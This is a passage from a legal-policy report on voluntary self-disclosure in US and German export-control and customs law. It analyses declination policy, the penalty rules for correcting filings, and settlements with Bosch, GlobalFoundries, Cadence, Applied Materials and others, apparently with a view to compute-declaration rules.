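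The National Security Division's previous policy, which the Department of Justice (2024) issued in March 2024, promised less. A company that disclosed, cooperated and remediated could presume that it would get a non-prosecution agreement and pay no fine, unless there were aggravating factors such as a grave threat to national security. A declination is better because the company does not have to spend years under an agreement. Even before the new policy took effect, the division had gone further than its presumption and declined to prosecute two organizations.

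### The Bosch case

The division first applied the new policy in June 2026, to the German technology company Robert Bosch. Two of its German subsidiaries had sold about $72.4 million of sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates without the required US licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026) reports 109 violations between September 2020 and September 2024. Nearly all the money came from Bosch Sensortec's sales of small motion and pressure sensors for phones, wearable devices and cars.

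Bosch made most of these sensors in Germany, with machines from another non-American company. But the machines were a direct product of US technology or software, so under a rule that BIS had expanded in August 2020, selling the sensors to Huawei required a license.

On August 25, 2020, a Bosch compliance employee told Sensortec's managers by email that the rule did not affect them as long as their products contained less than 25 percent US content. The employee had mixed up two rules, one about what is inside a product and one about the equipment that makes it. A Sensortec executive relied on the email for years.

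Several people gave Bosch reason to doubt it. In September 2020, a contractor that assembled and tested chips warned Sensortec in writing that sending Huawei anything it had worked on might be illegal. Two days after the contractor's first letter, Bosch's US compliance staff sent detailed questions about production equipment. The executive asked to be excused from answering because of the global chip shortage, and the compliance staff did not follow up. In February 2021, another compliance employee correctly advised that products made with the machines must not go to Huawei. Factory staff signed the machine supplier's certification anyway, after the executive sent them the August 2020 email.

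The warnings continued in 2023. In May, an employee forwarded correct guidance to Sensortec's chief, who passed it to the same executive. The executive met the employee in person, and BIS found no evidence that anyone pursued the matter afterward. In June, a prospective manufacturer told Sensortec about the $300 million penalty BIS had imposed on the disk-drive maker Seagate for selling to Huawei. Sensortec's chief concluded that the manufacturer was an unsuitable supplier.

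When Bosch finally identified the violations, it stopped the sales and hired outside lawyers. It disclosed the matter to the National Security Division and BIS before finishing its own investigation. In the declination letter of June 15, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) gave four reasons for not prosecuting: Bosch's timely disclosure, its cooperation, its remediation and the adequacy of the BIS penalty. As part of the remediation, Bosch added 66 people to its trade compliance organization. For most of the period, its US export-control team had consisted mainly of two people, one of whom worked on export controls only part-time.

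The department called the disclosure timely without saying when Bosch made it or when Bosch discovered the violations. If Bosch "became aware" in September 2020, when the contractor's warning arrived, it disclosed years late. The department evidently measured timeliness from when Bosch recognized that it had broken the law. That approach is fair to a confused company, but it also lets a company delay that starting point by not looking into warnings.

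BIS set its penalty at $36,184,680, which is, to the nearest dollar, half the value of the sales. That is also BIS's ceiling for a disclosed, non-egregious case. BIS could have reached the figure another way, but the simplest reading is that it classed the case as non-egregious and gave no further reduction for cooperation or remediation. Disclosing halved Bosch's maximum penalty, from about $72.4 million to about $36.2 million.

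The Justice Department also required Bosch to give up its pre-tax profits of $11,430,098, but it credited $7,829,069 of the payment to BIS against that sum. That left $3,601,029 for Bosch to pay under the declination, and BIS credited that amount against its own penalty. Bosch therefore paid the two agencies $36,184,680 in total, the same amount it would have owed BIS alone.

That total is more than three times the profit, so Bosch would have been better off never making the sales.

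### Does a declination let willful crime go unpunished?

Critics can object that declinations spare companies that broke the law on purpose, since a promise not to prosecute matters most to companies whose conduct was, or might have been, willful. Suppose a distributor knowingly sells $10 million of chips to a forbidden buyer and makes a $2 million profit. If it later qualifies for a declination, it owes the Justice Department that $2 million. If it paid nothing else, it would be no worse off than if it had never made the sale.

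BIS can add a civil penalty of up to $10 million if it finds this disclosed case egregious, so the punishment for a willful violator that qualifies for a declination depends largely on BIS's discretion.

The Bosch case does not settle the question, because it may not have involved a crime. Bosch said its mistakes were not willful. Prosecutors recorded this in the letter without endorsing or rejecting it, and decided "not to investigate further". They also found no aggravating circumstances, despite four years of sales and repeated warnings.

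An earlier case is more informative because someone did act willfully. Jonathan Soong worked for the Universities Space Research Association (USRA), which distributed software under a contract with NASA. According to the Department of Justice's *In re Universities Space Research Association*, Soong arranged the sale of flight-control software to a Chinese university on the Entity List, used an intermediary to hide the export and later fabricated evidence of background checks on the buyer. After USRA discovered this and told the department's National Security Division, Soong pleaded guilty. He was sentenced to 20 months in prison, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The division declined to prosecute USRA in April 2025. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ National Security Division Issues Second Declination Under Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2025) calls the facts analogous to those of the division's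 first declination, for the laboratory supplier MilliporeSigma in May 2024.

The department's main reply to the criticism is that declinations help it pursue the individuals responsible. The USRA case supports this reply, because the department credited USRA's disclosure and cooperation with leading to Soong's conviction. The Bosch letter likewise doesn't protect any individual from prosecution, although the department did not announce charges against anyone when it published the declination.

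But USRA was an easy case. Soong had deceived the organization and taken more than $160,000 in licensing fees, so USRA had good reason to turn Soong in. A company would find it much harder to disclose a scheme that its top managers had ordered, because those managers would have to approve the disclosure and the company would then have to name them to prosecutors. The policy will probably lead companies to disclose more mistakes and crimes by rogue employees than crimes directed by top managers.

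Defenders of declinations can also argue that the government learns of violations it would otherwise miss. Andrews and colleagues give this some support, writing that some companies choose to fix the problem quietly because they think the department may never find out, and that they can still earn credit for cooperation if it does. It's harder to show that any particular case would have stayed hidden. Several of Bosch's suppliers, for example, had written to it about the Huawei restrictions, and any of them could have reported it to BIS.

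### Telling one agency but not another

A company that thinks it made an innocent mistake may want to tell only BIS. Reporting to the National Security Division suggests that the company may have committed a crime, and the company must then cooperate much more extensively if it wants a declination. But not reporting to the division is risky, because a company often can't tell whether anyone acted willfully until it has read its employees' emails.

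Suppose an exporter notifies BIS on March 1 of what looks like a classification error. In June, its lawyers find messages showing that a sales manager knew the shipments needed a license. If the exporter goes to the National Security Division that week, before the division has heard about the case, it may still qualify for a declination. If it instead waits until it files its full report with BIS in August, and BIS refers the case to the department in July, the department will already know about the misconduct. The exporter will probably have lost the guarantee, and it may also have lost the near-miss terms because it never made a good-faith report to the department. It would keep its BIS discount, but settling with BIS would not protect it from prosecution.

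Under the 2026 policy, prosecutors may accept a good-faith disclosure to another agency "if appropriate under the circumstances". They may also count it toward cooperation and remediation, but companies cannot rely on this in advance.

If a company tells only the Justice Department, neither BIS nor OFAC has to treat that report as a disclosure to itself, and a later report to OFAC may not meet OFAC's timing rule. BIS's timing rule is less of an obstacle, because the company could argue that its own report to prosecutors is not "another source" of the government's information. Notifying regulators and prosecutors on the same day avoids most of these problems, so a company that suspects willful conduct should include the Justice Department's National Security Division from the start.

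## Rules for correcting a filed declaration

Most of the rules described so far concern forbidden shipments and payments, but an inaccurate compute declaration would be a violation even if everything it described was legal. Trade law already covers such errors in the forms that exporters and importers file. An exporter must correct a wrong form and may still owe a penalty. A careless importer who discloses in time owes only the missing duty and interest, and for some claims the law promises no penalty.

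### The duty to correct an export filing

US exporters report most shipments through a government database, the Automated Export System. Each filing gives the type, quantity and value of the goods, the recipient and the country of final destination. The Census Bureau compiles trade statistics from these filings, and enforcement agencies use them to look for illegal exports.

The Census Bureau's *Foreign Trade Regulations* (2026) require exporters to report accurately what they know when they file and to send changes as soon as they learn of them. Suppose an exporter reports 100 processors on March 1, based on its warehouse list, and finds on March 20 that it shipped 110. The filing reported what the exporter knew on March 1, but if the exporter still has not corrected it in May, the regulations treat that failure as a violation in its own right. BIS, by contrast, generally does not treat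 failure to disclose a past violation as a separate offense.

Some corrections have fixed deadlines. If the database rejects a filing, the exporter must fix it before the goods leave, or within five days of export if the exporter has permission to file after departure. If the database accepts the filing but returns a warning, the exporter has four days to correct it. Software will not detect a plausible but wrong count, and the only deadline for correcting that kind of error is "as soon as possible".

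The civil penalty for a false filing is at most $10,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation. The penalty for a late filing is up to $1,100 a day, with the same $10,000 cap. A filing more than ten days late counts as a failure to file, even if the exporter noticed the omission before the government did. Knowingly submitting false information is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

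### Disclosing a filing violation to the Census Bureau

An exporter that corrects its record in the database must also send the Census Bureau a self-disclosure if it wants leniency for the original error. The timing test is the same as BIS's. As with BIS, senior management must authorize the disclosure, and the exporter gains no enforceable right to a lower penalty. The Census rule sets no 180-day limit for submitting the full account, and once the exporter completes it, the disclosure is treated as made on the date of the first notice. A March 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) shortened other parts of these regulations but did not change the duties to correct or the disclosure procedure.

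The Commerce Department has delegated enforcement to BIS and the Department of Homeland Security, so the Census Bureau does not impose the penalties itself. The Bureau can close the matter with a letter or refer it to BIS. It may also pass the exporter's report to customs and immigration investigators.

The account must explain when and how each violation occurred. For a failure to correct, that should include the date the exporter learned of the error, because the duty to correct began then. This makes it harder for an exporter that discloses late to leave out how long it knew. The exporter can still be vague, as in the Census Bureau's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure Sample Letter* (2019), which opens with a fictional widget maker that "recently" discovered a problem with its filings.

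### When BIS sees only a filing error

BIS treats immaterial errors in these filings as minor violations. If a filing error was the only violation, BIS's *§ 764.5 Voluntary self-disclosure* (2025) also allows the firm to service or resell the goods without the BIS permission it would otherwise need, as long as it first notifies BIS's enforcement office and corrects the entry with the Census Bureau.

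The same filing mistake may or may not qualify, depending on the transaction behind it. The exporter that reported 100 processors and shipped 110 made only a filing error if its license covered 120. If its license covered 100, ten processors left the country without authorization, and the exporter needs permission before it services them.

### Prior disclosure to customs

Importers get a more definite promise. The customs statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 19—Customs Duties*, penalizes material false statements and omissions only if they result from fraud, gross negligence or negligence. Clerical errors and mistakes of fact are not violations unless they are part of a pattern of negligence. The eCFR's *Special Procedures for Certain Violations* defines a clerical error as one made when someone "intends to do one thing but does something else", for example by copying a number wrongly. If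 a computer then repeats the wrong number in later filings, the repetition alone does not create a pattern of negligence. But an importer cannot plead a mistake of fact if the mistake resulted from neglecting a legal duty.

For violations outside these exceptions, an importer can limit its penalty through "prior disclosure". The eCFR's *§ 162.74 Prior disclosure* requires the importer to identify the goods and the shipments, say which statements were false, explain how and when they occurred, and supply the correct information. It has 30 days to send details it does not yet know, and customs can extend that period. It must generally confirm an oral disclosure in writing within ten days. An importer with thousands of entries may estimate its errors from a statistical sample if customs approves the method. An operator with chips at many sites might want a similar option.

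The importer must also pay the duty it owes, either when it discloses or within 30 days after customs calculates the amount. If it does not pay, it loses the protection.

Suppose an importer buys servers for $10 million but declares a value of $8 million, and the duty is 5 percent. The government has lost $100,000. Assume that the servers' domestic value, meaning their value in the United States, is $11 million, and that a year's interest on the missing duty comes to 7 percent. The maximum penalties are then:

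| State of mind | Without prior disclosure | With prior disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $200,000 | $7,000 |
| Gross negligence | $400,000 | $7,000 |
| Fraud | $11 million | $100,000 |

The importer owes the missing $100,000 in every case. Without disclosure, the penalty is capped at twice the lost duty for negligence, four times the lost duty for gross negligence, and the full domestic value of the goods for fraud. With disclosure, a negligent or grossly negligent importer pays only interest on top of the duty, and a fraudulent one pays a penalty equal to the lost duty. Customs also cannot seize the goods over a violation the importer disclosed in time.

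A false chip count would be more like a false statement about duty-free goods. If the servers in the example were duty-free, the maximum penalties without disclosure would be 20 percent of their dutiable value for negligence ($2 million), 40 percent for gross negligence ($4 million) and still $11 million for fraud. With disclosure, the fraudulent importer would pay at most 10 percent of the dutiable value ($1 million). The negligent importer would pay nothing, because interest is charged on lost duty and there would be none.

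Penalties for fraud are so much higher than for negligence that a dishonest importer has a strong reason to describe its lie as carelessness. In court, the government must prove fraud by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard. For negligence, it only has to prove that the importer made a false statement, and the importer must then show that it was not negligent. An importer that lied about the duty-free servers and discloses in time could therefore save up to $1 million if customs cannot prove fraud.

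An importer can also delay reporting an honest mistake without turning it into fraud. Suppose an importer carelessly understates the value of some goods, discovers the error a month later and says nothing for two years. The false statement still resulted from negligence, so disclosing it before customs finds it would limit the penalty to interest. The interest grows with the delay, but it mostly offsets the benefit of having kept the money. On duty-free goods, waiting costs nothing unless customs finds the error first.

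### When a customs investigation begins

An importer must make a prior disclosure before customs begins a formal investigation, or before learning that one has begun. To begin one, customs only has to record in writing the date on which it found facts, or received information, that made it believe a violation was possible.

An importer that discloses after that date can still qualify if it proves it did not know about the investigation. The importer is presumed to have known if, for example, a customs agent had already asked about that kind of violation, requested specific records about it or seized the goods, but it can try to rebut this presumption. If customs denies protection because an investigation had already begun and then seeks a penalty, it must attach the written record of the start date to any required notice of the proposed penalty, which makes it harder for customs to invent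 an earlier date afterward.

The test handles the earlier example of the customs officer's database note better than BIS's or OFAC's test does, because an exporter that knew nothing of the note could qualify, while one that a contact at the port had tipped off could not. The firm bears the burden of proof, so any doubt about what it knew would count against it. But ignorance is difficult to prove, and a conversation at the port may leave no record.

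Officials can also block importers' disclosures by announcing investigations early. Barnes Richardson's *Challenging Customs Denial of Prior Disclosure* describes a 2010 dispute in which importers believed that staff at some ports were using routine forms for this purpose. The forms, a request for information and a notice of action, purported to tell the recipient that an investigation had started.

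Disclosing only part of a problem is risky. Customs sends every prior disclosure to its investigators for checking, and the importer gets no protection for further violations they find.

### A promise of no penalty for some claims

Some customs rules go further and create a safe harbor. An importer may pay less duty, or none, if its goods count as North American under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA). Under the eCFR's *§ 182.122 Corrected claim or certification of origin by importers*, an importer that claims this wrongly faces no civil or administrative penalty if it corrects the claim "promptly and voluntarily". It must also pay the missing duty.

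Under the eCFR's *§ 182.124 Framework for correcting claims or certifications of origin*, an importer corrects an error "promptly" if it does so before a formal investigation begins, before one of the events from which customs would presume knowledge (such as an agent's questions), or within 30 days of becoming aware of the error. Meeting any one of these tests is enough, so an importer that found an error in January 2024 and corrected it in January 2026 acted "promptly" if no formal investigation had begun. The 30-day test helps an importer that first learns of its error from an investigator.

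The safe harbor excludes fraud and any claim an importer makes after learning that a claim for the same goods in the same circumstances was invalid. A company that imports the same part every week has good reason to act quickly, because each new claim it makes after discovering the error falls outside the safe harbor. This incentive is much weaker for an importer that made a single false claim and has no further shipments.

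The statute also covers exporters and producers who certify where their goods came from. If a certificate was correct when issued but later became wrong because circumstances changed, its issuer commits no violation if it promptly and voluntarily notifies everyone it gave the certificate to. Similarly, a correct compute declaration would become wrong if chips moved to another site after they were counted.

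The Australian trade agreement's rules, also in the eCFR, give importers one year from the date of an incorrect claim to correct it. A correction within that year qualifies even if customs is already investigating, but fraud is again excluded. This rule is simpler to apply because nobody has to establish when the importer discovered the error. However, an importer who discovers an honest mistake on the second day can wait almost a year to correct it.

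### Germany's exemption for negligent breaches

German export-control law also had a no-penalty rule, but only for certain breaches of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act (English text in Respectus, *Aussenwirtschaftsgesetz (AWG) v. 6. Juni 2013*, 2013). As worded before a February 2026 reform, section 22(4) barred authorities from pursuing these breaches as administrative offenses, which carry fines. The rule applied only if the company had committed the breach negligently, found it through its own internal controls, reported it to the responsible authority before that authority began investigating, and taken reasonable steps to prevent a breach with the same cause.

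The section required a company to discover the problem internally, which the US timing tests do not. A company that reported a problem only after a customer threatened to expose it would have had trouble showing that its own controls had found it. But the section set no deadline for reporting a problem after discovery. A company could have found an error in March, reported it in November, and still met the conditions if nobody had started investigating.

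Germany's exemption from fines covered only negligent breaches listed in section 19(2) to (5), which were mainly procedural, such as giving incorrect or incomplete information in an application. It did not cover negligent versions of the more serious acts in section 18, such as exporting dual-use goods without a required license. Those fell under section 19(1), according to the Bundesbank's *Auszug aus dem AWG*, an extract from the act.

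The 2026 reform implemented an EU directive on sanctions crimes, and a Bundestag committee report describes sections 18 and 19 as the reform's main focus. The law firm Heuking (2026) explained that many intentional violations would become crimes instead of administrative offenses. Trading goods in breach of an EU sanctions ban now carries three months to five years in prison under the new section 18 (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Straftatbeständen und Sanktionen bei Verstößen gegen restriktive Maßnahmen*, 2026). The exemption depended on the list of offenses in section 19, so a company can no longer rely on the old wording without checking it against the revised act.

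### The correction rules compared

| Rule | What the firm must do | Deadline | State of mind | Relief | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Census self-disclosure** | Correct the filing and report the violation | Correct as soon as possible; disclose before a US agency has the information from another source and has begun an inquiry | No type excluded, but aggravating factors may outweigh disclosure | Discretionary reduction | Account of when and how the violation occurred |
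| **BIS, pure filing error** | Notify BIS and correct the filing | Same inquiry test | Short report unavailable for willful or reckless conduct | Usually a warning letter or no action | Short description; BIS may demand a full account |
| **Customs prior disclosure** | Explain the false statement and pay lost duty | Before an investigation begins, or before the firm knows of it | Relief differs for negligence and fraud | Interest only for negligence; up to the lost duty for fraud, or 10% of dutiable value if no duty was lost | Firm proves it did not know of an investigation; government proves fraud |
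| **USMCA correction** | Correct the claim and pay lost duty | Before an investigation or a listed warning event, or within 30 days of awareness | Fraud excluded | No civil or administrative penalty | Written statement with the correct information |
| **German exemption, before February 2026** | Report the breach and prevent a repeat | Before the authority begins investigating | Negligence only | No administrative fine | Discovery through internal controls and reasonable preventive steps |

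The rules that promise no penalty exclude fraud, while the customs rule accepts disclosures of fraud but sets a higher penalty for it. Neither requires a firm that made a careless error to report it soon after discovering it, as long as the authority has not begun investigating. The Census rules come closest to penalizing that delay because they require an exporter to correct an error as soon as it knows of it, but any penalty reduction for disclosing is discretionary.

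### A false count that hid a forbidden sale

Suppose a US distributor reports that it shipped 100 processors to a licensed buyer in Singapore. It actually exported 160, and the other 60, worth $1.8 million, went to a Chinese company without the required license. Six months later, the distributor wants to correct the count.

Changing 100 to 160 would not be enough, because the filing would still be false if it named only the Singapore buyer. The new number might also lead officials to ask where the extra processors went. The Census rules direct firms to disclose suspected violations involving controlled goods to the agency that controls them, which here is BIS. The false filing could cost the distributor about $10,000, but the unlicensed sale could cost far more. If the distributor discloses the sale, BIS's maximum penalty is $900,000 in a non-egregious case and $1.8 million in an egregious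 one, and these amounts double if it doesn't. If its managers knew what they were doing, both the filing and the sale may be crimes, and correcting the count does not prevent prosecution for either.

Customs law also treats the false statement separately from the transaction it hid. If the 60 processors were instead duty-free imports that a US company left off its customs entry because it had bought them from a sanctioned seller, prior disclosure would cap the customs penalty for fraud at $180,000, or 10 percent of the processors' value. OFAC could still penalize the purchase, and might refuse VSD credit if the importer told customs before telling OFAC. The USMCA safe harbor would not protect an importer that made a fraudulent claim of origin to hide such a purchase.

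Germany's old exemption would not have helped a company that deliberately hid an illegal export. A careless company could have earned relief for an inaccurate report covered by the exemption, but it would still have faced a fine for negligently exporting without a license. Disclosing the wrong count would then have drawn attention to the unlicensed export, which was the more serious breach.

Firms whose wrong counts accidentally concealed illegal sales face the same problem in the United States, because civil liability for such sales is strict. A firm that discovers 60 missing processors therefore has to find out where they went before it can tell which rule, if any, will protect it.

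## What settled cases and filing counts show

BIS's recent settlements give a rough idea of how much self-disclosure reduces penalties. In the four self-disclosed cases below with a published transaction value, penalties ranged from 3 to 53 percent of that value. In three large technology cases without disclosure credit, two penalties were about twice the transaction value and the third was 27 percent of it. Disclosers usually did better, but not always, and companies that reported similar-looking mistakes received very different penalties.

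| Company and settlement date | Goods and buyer | Disclosure | Transaction value | Penalty | Penalty as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GlobalFoundries**, November 2024 | Silicon wafers for a listed Chinese chip packager | Yes | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 2.9% |
| **Integra**, December 2024 | Transistors for Russian buyers | Yes | $6.68 million | $3.3 million, of which $1.5 million suspended | 49.4% |
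| **Exyte**, December 2025 | Factory equipment for the Chinese chipmaker SMIC | Yes | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 52.6% |
| **Teledyne FLIR**, February 2026 | Thermal cameras for China and Hong Kong | Yes, for at least part | Not published | $1 million | Unknown |
| **Bosch**, June 2026 | Sensors and software for Huawei | Yes | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50.0% |
| **Seagate**, April 2023 | Hard disk drives for Huawei | None credited | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27.2% |
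| **Cadence**, July 2025 | Chip-design tools for a Chinese military university | No | $45.3 million | $95 million | 210% |
| **Applied Materials**, February 2026 | Chipmaking machines for SMIC | None credited | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 200% |
| **California brush maker**, April 2026 | Brushes for two listed Chinese companies | None reported | $400,088 | $1.7 million, all suspended | 425% |

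### Two disclosed mistakes, six weeks apart

The exporter described earlier, whose data-entry error led to 74 unlicensed shipments, was the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries. According to BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024), the company sent 5,697 wafers to SJ Semiconductor between February 2021 and October 2022. SJ Semiconductor tests and packages chips for other companies. BIS had put it on the Entity List in December 2020 because of its ties to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

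An employee made the data-entry error before SJ Semiconductor was listed, entering GlobalFoundries' customer as the recipient when the wafers were going to SJ Semiconductor on the customer's behalf. SJ Semiconductor's name appeared in the address field of every order, but the software screened only the companies entered as buyer and recipient.

A second customer also used SJ Semiconductor, and the entry for that customer was correct. The software blocked those shipments, GlobalFoundries applied for a license, and BIS granted it in August 2021. The company was obeying the rule for one customer while breaking it for another, which makes the clerical explanation easy to believe. The license also suggests that BIS might have licensed the other shipments, which the penalty guidelines treat as a mitigating factor.

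The $500,000 penalty was very small by any measure in the guidelines. The statutory maximum was about $48.5 million, counting the greater of $364,992 or twice the shipment's value for each of the 74 shipments. Disclosure by itself lowered the ceiling for a non-egregious case from $17.1 million to about $8.55 million, and other considerations must explain the rest of the reduction. BIS (2024) attributed the "significant reduction" to disclosure, cooperation and remedial measures together, without giving a figure for any of them.

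Six weeks later, BIS settled with Integra Technologies, a California company that makes radio-frequency transistors. The *Settlement Agreement* covers 94 shipments to eight Russian buyers through two distributors. BIS had begun requiring a license for such transistors on February 24, 2023, and the first illegal shipment left three days later. Integra had no procedure for checking changes in the rules. It noticed its error in October 2023, promptly stopped the shipments and disclosed them.

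The penalty was $3.3 million, just below the $3.34 million ceiling for a disclosed, non-egregious case, even though this sounds like an honest correction. BIS suspended $1.5 million of it because Integra had shown that it could not easily pay, not because of the disclosure. If Integra pays the other $1.8 million in installments and follows the terms for three years, BIS will waive the suspended part, and Integra will have paid 27 percent of the transaction value instead of 49 percent.

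Integra's case was more serious, which explains at least some of the difference. Integra knew its buyers were Russian because it required distributors to name them. Its transistors can be used in radar systems, and in July 2023 BIS put that product category on a list of goods important to Russia's war effort. Several shipments came after that. Integra told BIS it had believed its own products were suitable only for civil use. BIS still called Integra's reduction "significant," the word it had used for a company that paid one-seventeenth as large a share.

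Neither penalty seems to have depended much on how quickly the company reported its violations. Integra found its error in October 2023 and was apparently quick to report it. GlobalFoundries made its last charged shipment on October 26, 2022, and its first disclosure 164 days later, on April 8, 2023. BIS did not publish when GlobalFoundries discovered the problem, so the company may have reported it within days or waited five months.

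### Why Exyte paid more than half

Exyte is a German engineering company whose work includes designing and building chip factories. Its Shanghai subsidiary worked on a factory for SMIC's Beijing company, which was on the Entity List. On 13 occasions in 2021 and 2022, the subsidiary caused Chinese suppliers to deliver equipment subject to US export rules to that factory. BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* lists 884 items, nearly all of them flowmeters and pressure transmitters. The items were "EAR99", meaning they fell under the export regulations but were not on BIS's list of specifically controlled items. EAR99 goods can usually be supplied without a license, but not to a buyer on the Entity List.

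The subsidiary knew that SMIC Beijing would receive the equipment but did not realize that American law required a license when one company in China delivered goods to another. Exyte investigated after learning of the deliveries, disclosed them, hired outside lawyers and improved its compliance program.

The base penalty in a disclosed, non-egregious case was capped at half the transaction value, or $1,425,015, and Exyte paid $74,985 more. The order does not give the case's classification. BIS may have classed it as egregious, which would have raised the cap to at least $2.85 million, and then reduced the penalty. Or it may have started at or near the lower cap and added to the penalty for aggravating factors. The second explanation seems a little more likely, because BIS accepted that the subsidiary had misunderstood the law and blamed Exyte's "inadequate corporate compliance controls".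 But BIS can find a case egregious without willfulness, and the buyer was part of a company that the US government associates with the Chinese military.

Lawyers disagreed about how to read the result. Edwards, a trade lawyer, argued in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) that disclosure had earned Exyte meaningful credit, since the statutory maximum was more than $5 million. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Imposes Admin Penalty for EAR99-Related Violations in China* (2026) puts that maximum at $5,700,060 and adds that disclosure probably helped Exyte avoid a denial of export privileges. It also stresses that BIS chose to charge a company over EAR99 goods after it had come forward. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke found the case unusual for the same reason, and because suppliers remote from Exyte made some of the deliveries.

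Comparing a penalty with the maximum can overstate what disclosure saved, because BIS can impose the maximum only for an egregious violation that the company did not disclose, or after a contested proceeding. If BIS would have treated Exyte's case as non-egregious even without a disclosure, the relevant ceiling was $2.85 million, and disclosing saved the company perhaps half of that.

Troutman Pepper Locke asked whether BIS was becoming less lenient toward disclosers under the Trump administration, and noted that nearly all of the bureau's most experienced senior staff had left within a year. Under the previous leadership, GlobalFoundries settled for 2.9 percent and Integra for 49 percent. Exyte and Bosch settled later, for 53 and 50 percent. Since Integra's percentage was nearly as high as theirs, a policy change by new leadership cannot fully explain the difference between these settlements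 and GlobalFoundries'.

Three of the four known ratios are within three percentage points of 50 percent. BIS may have come to treat half the transaction value as the normal penalty for a serious disclosed violation, although its guidelines describe that amount as an upper limit. Three cases are too few to show that it has. If it has, companies would find penalties easier to predict, but those that reported within a week would gain little over those that waited a year.

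### Several violations in one settlement

Teledyne FLIR, which makes thermal cameras, settled 19 charges for $1 million in February 2026. BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC* covers violations that the company clearly disclosed and at least one that it may not have disclosed.

The oldest charges concern a rule for foreign-made products. If controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of such a product's value, the product generally needs the same license as an American one. FLIR, as the company was then called, undervalued the American parts in cameras it made in Sweden, for example by not counting the lens, so it wrongly concluded that it could send the cameras to China without a license. FLIR discovered the problem during a 2018 review and disclosed it, and the case was settled more than seven years later.

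BIS also charged FLIR with evasion. FLIR and a Chinese drone manufacturer agreed on a "market collaboration fee", designed partly to raise the price of a drone camera and so lower the American share of that price below 25 percent. For example, a $300 American component makes up 30 percent of the price of a $1,000 camera. Adding a $300 fee to the price lowers that share to 23 percent, although the camera is the same. BIS's order does not connect FLIR's 2018 disclosure with this arrangement.

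The newest charges, for eight shipments to a Hong Kong address, offer the best-documented example of a correction. In June 2024, BIS began listing certain addresses used by shell companies, regardless of the recipient's name. Teledyne soon asked its software supplier whether the screening program would catch them. The supplier said it was working on this and alerted customers around August. In February 2025, a Teledyne employee noticed a flagged transaction and reported it internally, and the company's disclosure "followed shortly thereafter". Nothing suggests that Teledyne was hiding the shipments, but it had known since mid-2024 that its software might have a gap, and it kept shipping to the address until December.

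BIS imposed one penalty for all of this and published no transaction values, so it is impossible to say how much Teledyne paid for the evasion and how much for the honest mistakes. At the fixed sum of about $374,000 per violation, the statutory maximum for nineteen violations was at least $7.1 million, so the penalty was at most 14 percent of the maximum. That was mild for a company with a record. BIS (2021) had already announced a $307,922 settlement with FLIR over misrepresentations to government agencies, and it called that violation egregious even though FLIR had disclosed it.

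### Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials

In August 2020, BIS began requiring licenses for many foreign-made products sold to Huawei, under the same rule that Bosch later broke. Besides Seagate, only two companies could make the hard disk drives Huawei needed, and both publicly stopped selling to it. Seagate announced that it would continue. According to BIS (2023), Seagate sold Huawei about 7.4 million drives over the next year, extended it more than $1 billion in credit and became its only hard drive supplier.

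BIS's announcement does not mention a disclosure by Seagate. Export Compliance Daily reported that Seagate maintained its drives were not subject to the American rules even after BIS had sent it a proposed charging letter. In April 2023, Seagate admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $300 million, which BIS estimated was more than twice the company's net profit from the sales.

Employees in China at Cadence, which sells software and hardware for designing chips, deliberately hid a customer's identity from the company's export compliance staff. The customer's name, Central South CAD Center, was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which the U.S. government had put on the Entity List in 2015 because of its supercomputers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* recounts that Cadence's head of sales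 in China told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive".

Cadence eventually stopped selling to the alias because of its link to the university. It then agreed to transfer the customer's contracts to Phytium, another company tied to the same university. Cadence never qualified for disclosure credit. According to Radical Compliance's *Cadence Pays $140M on China Exports*, BIS subpoenaed the company in 2020, so regulators told Cadence about the problem, not the other way around.

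BIS (2025) imposed a civil penalty of $95 million on Cadence for sales of $45.3 million. The penalty could slightly exceed twice the sales because the legal maximum for each transaction cannot fall below a fixed amount, however small the transaction, and because the sales figure leaves out the later transfers to Phytium. Cadence also pleaded guilty to conspiracy and agreed to nearly $118 million in criminal penalties. BIS and the prosecutors each credited part of the other's fines, so Cadence owed a little over $140 million in total, about three times the sales. Prosecutors cited its failure to disclose as one reason for the outcome. They took 20 percent off the maximum criminal fine for partial cooperation, and gave no more because Cadence had not volunteered some relevant messages or arranged interviews with certain employees in China.

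BIS gave Applied Materials the highest penalty the law allowed, although it accepted that the company had misread the rules. Applied Materials makes ion implanters, which chip factories use to embed charged atoms in silicon. In September 2020, BIS told the company by letter that it needed a license to send these machines to SMIC. The next day, a manager told employees that they needed "to go into hyper drive" on South Korea, where the company had a subsidiary. While its license applications were pending, the company began shipping partly built machines from Massachusetts to the subsidiary, which finished and tested them and sent them to SMIC.

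Applied Materials' trade staff believed that enough work in South Korea would make the machines South Korean. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* notes that this idea, "substantial transformation", comes from customs law and appears nowhere in the export regulations. The company's computer system blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block whenever a machine met a checklist based on that customs test.

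BIS (2026) announced a penalty of $252 million, which before rounding was exactly twice the transaction value. The company also agreed to two audits and a suspended three-year denial of export privileges. According to a company statement reported by Freifeld and Ward, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action.

Applied Materials could hardly have disclosed a violation that its trade staff did not believe existed. The incentive to report affects a company only after someone there doubts the legal advice and managers take the doubt seriously. Applied Materials had a strong reason not to question the advice, since it expected to lose up to $150 million a year in revenue on these machines if SMIC turned to other suppliers.

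### Separating disclosure from gravity

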